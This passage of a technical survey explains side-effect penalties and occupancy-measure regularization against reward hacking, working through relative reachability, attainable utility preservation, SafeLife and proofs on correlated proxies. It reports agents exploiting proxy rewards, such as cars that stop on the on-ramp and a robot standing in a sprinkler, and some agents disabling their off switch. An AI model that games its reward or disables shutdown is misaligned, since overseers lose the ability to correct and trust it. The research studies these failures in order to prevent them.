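where the sum is over all |S| states y. For a simple case, set γ = 1, so that only permanent losses count. Suppose the robot can stand in two places and there are ten vases, each whole or broken, which makes 2,048 states. With every vase whole, the robot can reach all of them. Breaking one vase puts half of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5.

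A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the robot can still return to the reference state. It would be 1 whether the robot broke one vase or ten, so a robot that had already broken one would have no reason to avoid breaking the others. The relative reachability penalty is 0.5 for one broken vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten. It penalizes larger harms more, but each additional vase adds half as much as the one before, and the tenth adds only 0.001.

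Krakovna and colleagues compared penalties in small gridworlds. In one, the shortest path to the goal involves pushing a box into a corner, but the agent can't get the box out again. Agents with no penalty or the simpler return-only penalty pushed the box into the corner. An agent with the relative reachability penalty took the slightly longer path instead.

The results also depended on the reference state. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carried a sushi dish to a hungry person. When the reference was the starting state, relative reachability led the robot to take the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it. In another gridworld, the robot earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. When the reference was the state that would have followed if the robot had never acted, most versions of the penalty led it to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing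 the effect of each action with the effect of skipping only that action avoided both problems.

For each penalty and gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights and kept the one that did best on a hidden measure of true performance. A designer who has not thought of the vase has no such measure, so the tests show that a suitable weight exists but not that such a designer could find it.

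Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with reward functions. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of that kind the agent could collect if it took action a now and then pursued Rᵢ as well as possible. The agent maximizes

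R̃(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Suppose the auxiliary values add up to 10 if the robot does nothing, and breaking the vase lowers each of them, for a total of 6. With their default λ of 0.67, breaking the vase costs 0.67 × 4/10, or about 0.27, while the reward for reaching the goal is 1.

The penalty applies to gains as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any reward, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests with the do-nothing reference, agents disabled the switch under the versions of relative reachability and attainable utility preservation that penalized only losses, but not under the versions that penalized any change.

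Turner and colleagues argue that random rewards can stand in for the true one because the ability to pursue one goal is correlated with the ability to pursue others. Damaging a factory's machines, for example, makes it harder to produce nearly anything there. In the gridworld with the box, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent the side effect, although none referred specifically to the box.

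The basic version failed a test in which the agent would shut down two steps later unless it disabled the switch. It compared disabling the switch with skipping a single step, which gave a penalty of 1 before scaling. Comparing it with actual shutdown would have given 250. A version that simulates several steps ahead can correct this, but it needs a model of the environment.

### SafeLife

SafeLife, a set of game levels based on Conway's Game of Life, is a much harder test. Cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors, so small disturbances can spread, and the levels have billions of possible states. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) gave agents tasks such as creating gray cells or removing red ones. The reward ignored the green patterns already on the grid. A separate score, which the agents never saw, measured how far the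 final green patterns differed from what they would have been without the agent.

The method used a single auxiliary reward, which was the number a neural network produced by compressing an image of the game. The network learned to do this from frames collected by moving at random. Nobody told the agent anything about green cells. The table compares this method with the same learning algorithm trained without a penalty.

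| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create gray cells, with more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create gray cells, with random sources of yellow cells | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Turner and colleagues also tested a penalty on the distance between the current state and the starting state. In the second and fourth tasks, this penalty prevented more side effects than attainable utility preservation did, but the agent earned less reward. When random sources kept adding yellow cells, the agent usually earned no reward, because the state changed whatever the agent did.

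In a separate set of runs on the first task, a penalty weight of 0.1 roughly halved side effects with almost no loss of reward. Higher weights prevented more side effects, but mainly by stopping the agent from doing its task.

| Final penalty weight λ | Side-effect score | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

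Using more auxiliary rewards also hurt performance, and with eight the average task reward fell to 0.2. This surprised Turner and colleagues, because in the small gridworlds more auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects without hurting performance. The SafeLife results are good evidence that a penalty can protect something that neither the reward nor the penalty mentions, but the amount of protection varied widely between tasks, and nobody has a theory that predicts how much there will be.

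### Which methods have proofs about the true reward

For attainable utility preservation itself, *Conservative Agency* proves only that the learning process converges. The theorem does not limit side effects such as broken vases.

An appendix to *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* comes closer to a guarantee for omitted values. If the agent can certainly get from one state to another, and back again, in at most k steps each way, then for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, the best achievable returns from the two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). This is because the agent can travel from either state to the other, at worst earning nothing on the way, and then follow the best policy from there. With γ = 0.99 and k = 5, the difference is at most 4.9% of the largest possible return.

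The bound holds even for rewards nobody has specified, but it covers what an agent could achieve if told the true reward, rather than what it achieves before then. For example, a robot that plays loud music all night may still leave every later option open. The bound also doesn't apply once a vase is broken, because the damage can't be undone.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, proved a result about the true reward itself. They assume that the true reward comes from a known probability distribution and that at each step there is a chance p that a person reveals it. Until then, the best policy is the one that maximizes

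(1 − p) · E[ R(s) ] + p · E[ V_R(s) ]

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The averages are over possible true rewards R, and V_R(s) is the best return available from state s under R. The agent should therefore weigh its best guess about the reward against its ability to serve whatever reward turns out to be correct.

They also rewrote this objective as the expected reward minus an impact penalty with weight p/(1 − p). If breaking the vase lowers the average future value by 2, the penalty for each step with a broken vase is 0.22 when p is 0.1 and 2 when p is 0.5. This penalty resembles the one in attainable utility preservation, except that it averages over all possible rewards and lets gains offset losses. If nobody ever reveals the true reward, the agent can do no better than maximize its initial guess.

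The proof covers the average over possible true rewards, so the agent can still do badly under an unlikely one. It also requires the distribution over those rewards to account for the omitted value. A distribution that treats all states alike makes a broken vase as likely to be desirable as a whole one, and protects the vase only because breaking it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues add that keeping many options open can be dangerous, because the agent may prevent people from correcting it.

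The main theorem for relative reachability concerns interference. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give an agent extra reward for staying able to reach possible future goals that it could also have reached by following a default policy. In a deterministic world, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability, and they proved that no policy earns more of the extra reward than the default policy does. The extra reward therefore gives the agent no reason to take the sushi off the belt, but the theorem doesn't bound how much true reward the agent might lose while pursuing its task.

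### Change and harm

Lindner and colleagues object that the size of a change can be a poor guide to its harm. In their example, an AI system runs a chemical plant with an impact penalty on the mass of waste released. If one process releases ten kilograms of oxygen and another with equal output releases one kilogram of poison, the penalty favors the poison. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because a high weight makes the system shut the plant down and a low one still favors the poison. The penalty would also discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost.

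Attainable utility preservation can treat the two kinds of waste differently if the designer chooses auxiliary rewards that distinguish them, but then the designer has to specify what matters, which the method was meant to avoid. With an explicit list of variables, the designer can handle the plant easily by setting a tolerance of zero for the poison and a high one for oxygen, but this helps only with poisons that someone has listed.

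Small actions can also have large, unpredictable effects. If a robot's movements eventually change the weather, every action leads to a very different world from inaction. The penalty then either stops the robot altogether or is too weak to prevent real harm. Ignoring fine details of the state helps somewhat, but even a coarse description would include the weather. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of single outcomes. If a storm is equally likely whether or not the robot moves, the comparison shows no effect, even though the storm comes on different days. As of their 2021 paper, they knew of no working method based on this idea.

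Undoing an earlier effect can be good or bad. Putting the rescued vase back on the belt defeats the purpose of the task. But if a robot opens the front door to go shopping, it may need to close the door behind it to keep the wind from knocking over a vase. Krakovna and colleagues showed that the robot has no reason to close the door if the penalty compares each action with skipping only that action. The robot incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty. They therefore prefer to compare with a default policy that runs from the beginning. This gives the robot a reason to close the door, but can also lead it to put the rescued vase back.

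Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal model to separate the two cases. The robot would not undo the consequences of completing its task, such as the vase's survival, but could undo its other effects, such as the open door. This works for tasks with a clear goal state, but they leave open how to extend it to tasks in which the robot earns reward continuously.

They also warn that the range of useful penalty weights may be narrow and hard to find safely, which is consistent with the sharp fall in reward in SafeLife. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the weight during use, raising it after a measured loss and lowering it otherwise. They prove that this keeps the long-run rate of such losses at or below a chosen target. However, if the measured loss doesn't include broken vases, the weight keeps falling even when the agent breaks them.

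## Is it better to limit the states a policy visits than the actions it takes?

A designer can also combine the two approaches by comparing a new policy with a trusted baseline policy on the states they visit, not just the actions they choose. This requires no list of protected variables. Laidlaw and colleagues, who developed the idea as a defense against flawed rewards, illustrate it with a simulated diabetes patient. The proxy reward prioritizes reducing the cost of insulin, so a policy trained on it tends to give slightly less insulin than the baseline. Each dose is close to what the baseline would give, so the action-distribution divergence is small. But the differences add up, and the patient's glucose often ends up far outside the healthy range. The two policies therefore have very different occupancy measures, which record how much time each spends at each glucose level.

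### Correlated proxies

Designers usually choose a proxy reward because it tracks what they want in the situations they have in mind. In the traffic simulation of Laidlaw and colleagues, the true reward is short commute times and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a definition by measuring the correlation between the two rewards over the states and actions of the baseline policy:

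r = E₀[ (R̃ − J(π₀, R̃))/σ̃ · (R − J(π₀, R))/σ ]

Here E₀ is an average over the baseline's occupancy measure, and σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations of the proxy and true rewards over that same measure. If r is above zero, R̃ is an r-correlated proxy. Rewards learned from data also fit the definition. If a learned reward's mean squared error on the baseline's behavior is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 0.9.

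The definition places no condition on states that the baseline never visits, where the two rewards can differ by any amount. Earlier definitions were stricter. Skalse and colleagues called a proxy unhackable only if optimizing it could never lower the true reward, and found that such a proxy must essentially be a rescaled copy of the true reward. Other researchers assumed that the proxy's error is below some constant everywhere, which is false in many realistic cases.

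In this framework, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for an r-correlated proxy earns less true reward than the baseline policy. In the traffic simulation, the optimized cars stop on the on-ramp and never merge. Highway traffic then flows freely, which raises the average speed, but the cars on the ramp never arrive. A mediocre policy that beats the baseline doesn't count as hacking, so whether a policy counts depends on the choice of baseline.

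### The theorem

Write μ and μ₀ for the occupancy measures of the new policy and the baseline, and χ² for the chi-squared divergence of μ from μ₀. Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues states that

(J(π, R) − J(π₀, R))/σ ≥ (1/r) · [ (J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃))/σ̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

for every policy π that avoids all state-action pairs the baseline never visits. The left side is the gain in true reward, measured in standard deviations. The right side is the gain in proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the baseline's occupancy measure, all divided by r.

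The proof takes four steps:

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the baseline, and call them Z̃ (proxy) and Z (true). The average of Z̃ · Z under the baseline is then r.
2. Let D = Z̃ − rZ, the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for. Its average under the baseline is zero, so its average under the new policy is Σ D · (μ − μ₀).
3. Write each term of this sum as √μ₀ · D times (μ − μ₀)/√μ₀. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. Here those sums are the baseline average of D² and the chi-squared divergence.
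4. The baseline average of D² is 1 − 2r² + r², or 1 − r². The new policy's average of Z̃ − rZ is therefore at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

Suppose r is 0.8 and χ² is 0.25. The penalty is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. If the proxy reward rises by 0.4 standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8, or 0.125. If the proxy rises by only 0.2, the bound is −0.125, so the true reward might fall.

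A poor proxy lowers the maximum guaranteed gain, even though the bound divides by r. A low r makes it harder for the bracket to be positive, and Laidlaw and colleagues proved that the bound can never exceed √χ² · (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. For χ² = 0.25, this ceiling is 0.25 when r is 0.8 and 0.05 when r is 0.2.

Dropping the constants gives an objective that an agent can optimize without seeing the true reward:

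maximize J(π, R̃) − λ · √χ², where λ = σ̃ · √(1 − r²)

The baseline incurs no penalty, so with the right λ, a perfect optimizer never ends up with less true reward than the baseline, though it may not end up with more. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed an environment in which some policy improves on the baseline under both rewards, but no policy has a positive bound. For every such r, they also constructed an environment in which maximizing the bound yields the best possible policy for the true reward. They found no general condition that separates the two cases.

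### Why the same penalty on actions can fail

Penalties on action distributions have no such guarantee. A small environment from the proof shows why, here with r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. A robot starts in one of four states and stays there unless it is next to an intact vase, in which case it can break the vase and move to the fourth state.

| State | Chance of starting there | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step | Baseline's share of time |
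|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy room | 0.375 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Messy room | 0.375 | −1 | −1 | 0.375 |
| Next to an intact vase | 0.24875 | −1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Next to a broken vase | 0.00125 | 1 | −1 | 0.125 |

The baseline breaks the vase with probability 0.01 per step. Its return is zero under both rewards. The two rewards agree three quarters of the time and disagree the rest, so their correlation is 0.5.

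Suppose a new policy breaks the vase with probability 0.02 per step. Its share of time next to an intact vase falls from 0.125 to 0.083, and its share next to a broken one rises to 0.167. The proxy return rises by 0.083 and the true return falls by the same amount. The KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions is 0.0039 next to the intact vase and zero elsewhere, which averages to only about 0.0003 over the new policy's time. A KL penalty would need a weight above 250 to cancel the gain in proxy reward.

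The occupancy penalty is much larger. Since both rewards depend only on the state, we need to compare only the shares of time spent in each state. This gives χ² ≈ 0.028 and a penalty of 0.87 × 0.17, or about 0.14. The penalty exceeds the proxy gain of 0.083, so the baseline scores higher on the penalized objective. The theorem's bound is about −0.12, so it does not guarantee an improvement, which is consistent with the actual loss of 0.083.

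Theorem A.5 generalizes the example to any penalty on actions that increases with an f-divergence, a family that includes KL divergence, chi-squared divergence and total variation distance. For each such penalty, there is an environment with a correlated proxy where some policy improves the penalized objective but lowers the true reward.

The proof fixes the penalty first and then picks an environment with γ so close to 1 that the penalty fails. The penalty also averages the divergence over time. If it summed the discounted divergences instead, the KL divergence in the example would be 0.033, a hundred times as large. A designer who knows the horizon can therefore still control the visited states through the actions. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate screens, includes a proof that a KL limit in every state bounds how far the distribution of visited states can drift. The limit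 has to be very strict, though, because small changes at every step can add up, as the bound derived earlier showed.

### Training with a discriminator

The action-distribution divergence is easy to compute, because a program can read off the probabilities that both policies give to each action. Nobody can read off an occupancy measure in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio μ/μ₀ with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell the two policies' behavior apart. Their algorithm, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), repeats these steps:

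1. Collect runs from the current policy and from the baseline policy.
2. Train the discriminator to distinguish state-action pairs in the two sets. With perfect training, its output d(s, a) equals the logarithm of μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a).
3. Estimate χ² as the average of e^d − 1 over the current policy's runs.
4. Subtract (λ/√χ²) · (e^d − 1) from the proxy reward of each state-action pair.
5. Update the policy on the adjusted rewards with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.

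With λ = 0.1 and χ² = 1, the chi-squared version subtracts 0.2 from the reward of a pair that the current policy visits three times as often as the baseline, and 9.9 if it visits the pair 100 times as often. A KL version subtracts λ times the natural log of that ratio, or 0.11 and 0.46. The chi-squared version discourages visits to states that are rare under the baseline much more strongly.

The exponential also makes training unstable, so Laidlaw and colleagues cap the size of the discriminator's adjustment and discard the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating χ². Without the cap, training crashed. A cap ten times higher or lower gave similar results. But any cap makes the penalty finite for states the baseline never visits, and the theorem requires an infinite penalty there.

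### Experiments in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method where ordinary training was known to exploit the proxy.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Baseline policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in merging traffic | Average speed | Short commutes | Learned copy of a model of human driving |
| Setting pandemic lockdowns | Public-health goals, without political cost | The same goals, with political cost | Learned copy of real and hand-written government strategies |
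| Giving insulin | Low insulin cost | Low health risk | Learned copy of a standard controller |
| Answering prompts | Score from a small reward model | Score from a reward model over 100 times larger | Language model before RLHF |
| Watering tomatoes in a gridworld | Tomatoes that appear watered | Tomatoes actually watered | Policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions |

In the gridworld, the robot can stand in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered to it. In the pandemic task, the proxy omits political cost entirely.

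For each task, they trained policies with several kinds of penalty and a range of weights, using five random seeds. The next table gives the median true reward at the best weight for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Prompts | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
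| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State occupancy, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| State occupancy, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| State-action occupancy, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action occupancy, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Baseline policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
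| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty was worse than the baseline in every task. Action penalties prevented the worst outcomes in every task, but gave no real gain over the baseline for pandemics or insulin. For traffic and insulin, the best occupancy penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the baseline and training on the true reward, but for pandemics it closed only 21%. The penalty thus corrected less well for the political cost omitted from the pandemic reward than for the badly chosen measure of traffic flow.

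Comparing state occupancy alone worked best for the pandemic task, while comparing state-action occupancy worked best for the traffic and insulin tasks. The theorem covers the state-only version if both rewards depend only on the state.

For the language model, the chi-squared penalty beat the baseline at every weight tested from 0.0008 to 0.08. The KL penalty beat it at only two of the nine weights tested, 0.025 and 0.08. A separate language model then compared the trained models' answers with the baseline's. The median win rates were close, at 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL. But win rates varied far more across seeds for KL, from 11.9% to 53.8%, than for chi-squared, from 52.0% to 54.0%, because one of the KL runs exploited the reward model.

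The main comparison uses the penalty weights that gave the most true reward, but a designer can't observe true reward and could choose a much worse weight. In the pandemic task, halving the best weight for state-action chi-squared lowered the median true reward from −11.2 to −27.2, far below the baseline. In the insulin task, the same penalty beat the baseline only for weights between 0.005 and 0.025. At 0.05, the largest weight tested, it scored −113, although the theory implies that a heavier penalty should only bring the policy back toward the baseline's −72.6. The theorem therefore doesn't fully describe what happens when neural networks approximate its objective.

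### Single replies and longer tasks

The prompt task has no separate results for occupancy penalties because the two kinds of penalty are the same there. RLHF usually treats the prompt as the state and the whole answer as one action. The share of time a policy spends on a prompt-answer pair is then the probability of the prompt times the probability of the answer given that prompt. Both policies receive the same prompts, so the prompt's probability cancels in the ratio μ/μ₀, leaving the ratio of the answer's probabilities under the two policies. Any f-divergence between the occupancy measures therefore equals the same divergence between the answer distributions, averaged over prompts.

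Laidlaw and colleagues also considered the case where each token is an action and the state is the text so far. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each text, so a change in an early choice shows up in every later state. They proved that in this case the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the discounted sum of the KL divergences between token choices. The penalties in current RLHF therefore already limit occupancy, which may be why they work better for chat models than for insulin pumps.

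Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two measures to differ once developers train agents over long conversations or with tools. Whether they do depends on how the state is defined. *Turn-PPO* (2025) defines it as the transcript of the environment's messages and the agent's replies, up to and including the environment's newest message. With this definition, the KL result still holds even if the tools return random outputs, because the probabilities of those outputs are the same for both policies and cancel. The measures differ when the state describes something outside the transcript, such as the files on a computer.

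Many different transcripts can produce the same files. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) proves a related inequality for a single step: the KL divergence between two models' full outputs is never smaller than the divergence between the state changes those outputs cause. An agent that finds a new sequence of commands with the same result would therefore incur a penalty on its actions but none on the states it reaches. Penalizing only states gives the agent more freedom to improve, but it doesn't cover anything people care about in the commands themselves. None of the paper's five experiments involved an agent with tools, so they don't show how large either effect is.

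### What happens to omitted values

Theorem 5.1 covers the whole true reward, including the parts nobody wrote down. Those parts affect the bound only through the correlation r and the standard deviation σ, which both describe the baseline's behavior. The penalty is therefore large enough to protect an unwritten value only if r accounts for it.

Suppose the baseline never breaks a vase. The vase's value is then constant over everything the baseline does, so it has no effect on r, however much the vase is worth. If the proxy is otherwise perfect, r is 1 and the recommended weight λ is zero. With any positive λ, the exact penalty for breaking the vase would be infinite, but with λ = 0 there is no penalty. The vase is then protected only by the theorem's condition that the new policy must avoid whatever the baseline never does, and someone would have to enforce that condition separately.

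The case of a rare harm is similar. Suppose the proxy has a standard deviation of 1, the true reward equals the proxy minus 100 for every step with a broken vase, and the vase is broken in one in a million of the baseline's steps, independently of the proxy reward. The correlation is then 0.995, which makes λ about 0.1. If a new policy spends 1% of its time with a broken vase, χ² is about 100 and the penalty is 0.1 × √100, or about 1. The expected harm is also 1, since 100 × 0.01 = 1. The penalty matches the harm because the chi-squared divergence grows quickly when a policy spends more time in states the baseline rarely visits.

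But this works only with the right λ. A person who checked 10,000 randomly chosen steps of the baseline's behavior would almost certainly see no broken vase and conclude that r is 1. The penalty would then have no weight, and the optimizer could break the vase for any small gain in proxy reward.

The theorem also lets one value fall if others make up for it, since it bounds only the total. A hard cap on χ² would protect each value separately. Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz step to any function V of states and actions gives

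|J(π, V) − J(π₀, V)| ≤ σ_V · √χ²

where σ_V is the standard deviation of V under the baseline. If the baseline spends 0.1% of its time with a broken vase, a cap of 0.1 on χ² allows at most about 1.1%. This bound needs neither r nor the proxy, so it passes the test for omitted values.

It also holds for quantities without an upper limit, as long as σ_V is finite. KL divergence between occupancy measures gives no such guarantee for heavy-tailed rewards, as Kwa and colleagues noted. The trading-agent policy described earlier had a KL divergence of only 0.0003, but its chi-squared divergence would be about 100 million.

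An occupancy measure can still miss values that depend on the order of events. Suppose one robot starts at a random one of two flower beds and alternates between them, while another picks one at random and stays there. At every step, each robot is at each bed with probability one half. If the state records only the robot's position, their state occupancy measures are identical, but the second robot lets half of the flowers die. A limit on whole trajectories would distinguish the robots, as would a state that includes how dry the soil is.

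### States the baseline never visits

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) looked for the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation between the proxy and true rewards. They could calculate it in states the baseline visits, but the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward in states the baseline never visits, so the reward there can be arbitrarily bad.

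For policies that stay within the baseline's states, they proved a tighter bound than Theorem 5.1. If G is the gain in proxy reward in standard deviations, the gain in true reward is at least

r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

also in standard deviations. In the four-state example, comparing states alone, this gives exactly −0.083, the true loss, whereas Theorem 5.1 gives −0.12. But a little algebra shows that the two bounds are positive under the same condition, namely when G is greater than √((1 − r²) · χ²). The new bound gives a better estimate of the gain or loss without certifying any additional policies.

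Their experiments show that the theorem's condition can fail in practice. In the traffic simulation, policies trained with ORPO spent about 0.04% of their time in state-action pairs that the baseline never visited. Liu and colleagues traced this to the discriminator, which gets too little training at each step to recognize such pairs. More training roughly halved the time spent there, but also lowered the true reward. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, they found no such pairs, though they warn that the discriminator may have failed to detect them. The failure matters most for harms that the baseline never causes, since the only protection against them is to avoid states the baseline never visits.

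Liu and colleagues' own method trains against the worst-case true reward. In the traffic task, it visited only the baseline's states and had a far better worst case than ORPO, at −268 standard deviations compared with −19,600. ORPO scored higher on the actual true reward in three of the five tasks, although Liu and colleagues point out that its weight had been chosen with access to that reward. In their run of the pandemic task, ORPO scored −12.8, below the baseline's −12.0.

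The tomato task shows how much such results can vary between papers and settings. Liu and colleagues ran ORPO with nine weights between 0.021 and 0.050, and it scored below 1 every time, while the baseline scored about 6. Laidlaw and colleagues had reported scores of about 8 or more at weights of 0.025 and 0.05. Liu and colleagues' own method scored 8.2 at its best setting but about 1 or less at four of the nine values of r they tried. Since nobody knows the true r in advance, they suggest starting with a moderate value.

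*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition of reward hacking but corrects the proxy reward instead of limiting the policy. It proves that optimizing the repaired reward does no worse than the baseline.

### When no penalty weight works

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, asked whether an occupancy penalty can distinguish a good improvement from an exploit. For each of four gridworlds, they trained a safe baseline policy, a policy that exploits the proxy, and a policy that maximizes the true reward. They then checked whether any weight λ would rank the true-reward policy above the other two.

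Suppose the baseline, the good policy and the exploiting policy earn proxy returns of 5, 8 and 20, and the last two are at distances of 2 and 4 from the baseline. The good policy beats the baseline only if the weight λ is below (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5. It beats the exploiting policy only if λ is above (20 − 8)/(4 − 2) = 6, so no value of λ makes it beat both.

The table shows how many of the ten random seeds had a suitable weight. "Soft" policies are more likely to choose actions with higher estimated values. "Near-greedy" policies choose the action with the highest estimated value, except on 5% of steps, when they act at random.

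| Policies and divergence | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, square root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Near-greedy, square root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Near-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

On average, a suitable weight existed in about a quarter of cases, and even then, different seeds might need different weights. No weight worked in the rocks and diamonds game, where a switch makes worthless rocks appear to earn ten points each.

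This is consistent with Theorem 5.1, which guarantees only that the agent won't do worse than the baseline. The test compares only three policies, while a real optimizer could settle on a fourth that improves slightly on the baseline without exploiting the proxy. Still, the results show that an occupancy penalty can rule out the best policy along with the exploit, especially when the best policy is far from the baseline.

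Opryshko and colleagues propose filtering the agent's experience instead. When the agent receives a reward that differs from its own prediction, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. The agent's current reward model and value estimates then score both copies, and the agent learns from the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed nearly as well as training on the true reward. In the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

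The method needs no baseline policy, but it needs initial data free of exploits, and without such data it did no better than ordinary training. A simpler version with no filter, which kept the initial reward model fixed, matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Much of the protection therefore came from the initial data. Opryshko and colleagues proved that accepting an experience lowers the true return by at most 2ε compared with rejecting it, where ε is the largest error in the agent's estimates of true return. If the observed reward never includes the vase, the estimates will omit it too, and ε can be as large as the vase's full value.

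## When do the two kinds of limit disagree?

The example of a factory that runs for 100 days can show when the two limits lead to different results. On a clean day, the factory makes 1 unit of output. On a dirty day, it makes 2 units but also releases 1 unit of pollution into a river. The proxy reward counts only output. The baseline policy runs the factory dirty with probability 0.1 each day, so on average it produces 110 units of output and 10 units of pollution.

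One agent has a behavior-space limit that requires its choice probabilities each day to stay within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the baseline's. Another agent has a state-space limit that requires total pollution not to exceed 10. Whoever wrote the second limit had to think of pollution, so pollution is an omitted value only for the first agent.

That agent raises the probability of a dirty day to 0.15. On average, it makes 115 units and releases 15 units of pollution, but because it chooses at random, it releases more than 20 in about 7% of runs. The agent with the state limit runs dirty on exactly 10 days, so it makes 110 units and never releases more than 10 units of pollution. The gap widens with time. Over 1,000 days, the behavior limit would allow an average of 150 units of pollution, while the state limit would still allow only 10 in total.

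### Dirtier fuel

Now suppose the fuel changes so that each dirty day releases 3 units of pollution. The agent with the behavior limit still runs dirty on 15% of days, so it releases 45 units on average. The agent with the state limit stops after three dirty days, because a fourth would bring the total to 12. It releases 9 units and makes 103 units of output.

The behavior limit still works formally, because the baseline would now release 30 units too. But people approved of the baseline when it released 10 units, so a behavior limit relies on the environment staying stable.

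The state limit doesn't, but it relies on up-to-date measurements. If the agent still assumed that a dirty day releases 1 unit, it would run dirty on 10 days and release 30 units.

### A filter the baseline never used

Next, the factory goes back to its original fuel and installs a filter. A filtered day yields 2 units of output and no pollution. The baseline has never used the filter, so the behavior limit allows it on at most 5% of days. The agent has no reason to choose the filter over extra dirty days, since both yield 2 units. It makes 115 units either way, and its average pollution can range from 10 to 15.

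A KL limit would never allow the filter, because the baseline never uses it and any use would make the divergence infinite. A limit of about 0.012 nats a day would still permit the same 15% of dirty days. If people added the filter to the baseline by running it themselves on 1% of days, the same limit would let the agent use it on up to about 3%.

The state limit allows the agent to use the filter every day, so it can make 200 units with no pollution. It might still include up to ten dirty days, because they earn the same reward as filtered ones.

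But suppose each filtered day also releases 1 unit of fumes that nobody measures. Neither agent has information about the fumes, so both behave as before. The behavior limit allows at most 5 units of fumes on average, the state limit allows 100, and a KL limit allows none. The state limit depends on a complete list of variables, and this list omits the fumes.

Neither limit can allow a harmless filter while blocking a harmful one, because the agent cannot tell them apart. The better choice depends on how often new methods have hidden harms. Pollution aside, using the filter every day instead of on 5% of days yields 85 more units of output and, if the filter is harmful, 95 more units of fumes. If p is the chance that the filter is harmful and each unit of fumes is as bad as losing w units of output, the state limit does better on average when 95pw is less than 85. For w = 10, this requires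 p to be below about 9%.

The behavior limit caps how often the agent uses the filter, but not how much harm each use does. If a filtered day did 1,000 units of harm, the limit would still allow an average of 5,000.

### A baseline that is usually dirty

In the final case, the factory has no filter and the baseline runs dirty on 90% of days. The behavior limit now allows 95%, for an output of 195 and pollution of 95. The state limit still allows 10 dirty days, for an output of 110. That is 80 units less than the baseline makes, a drop the factory's owner would notice immediately.

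The behavior limit also restricts improvement. Even with a large pollution penalty in the reward, the agent could reduce dirty days only to 85%. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) makes a similar argument about KL penalties. If the original model sometimes produces bad outputs, so does the policy with the highest penalized reward, and any policy that produces fewer than this policy does has a lower penalized reward.

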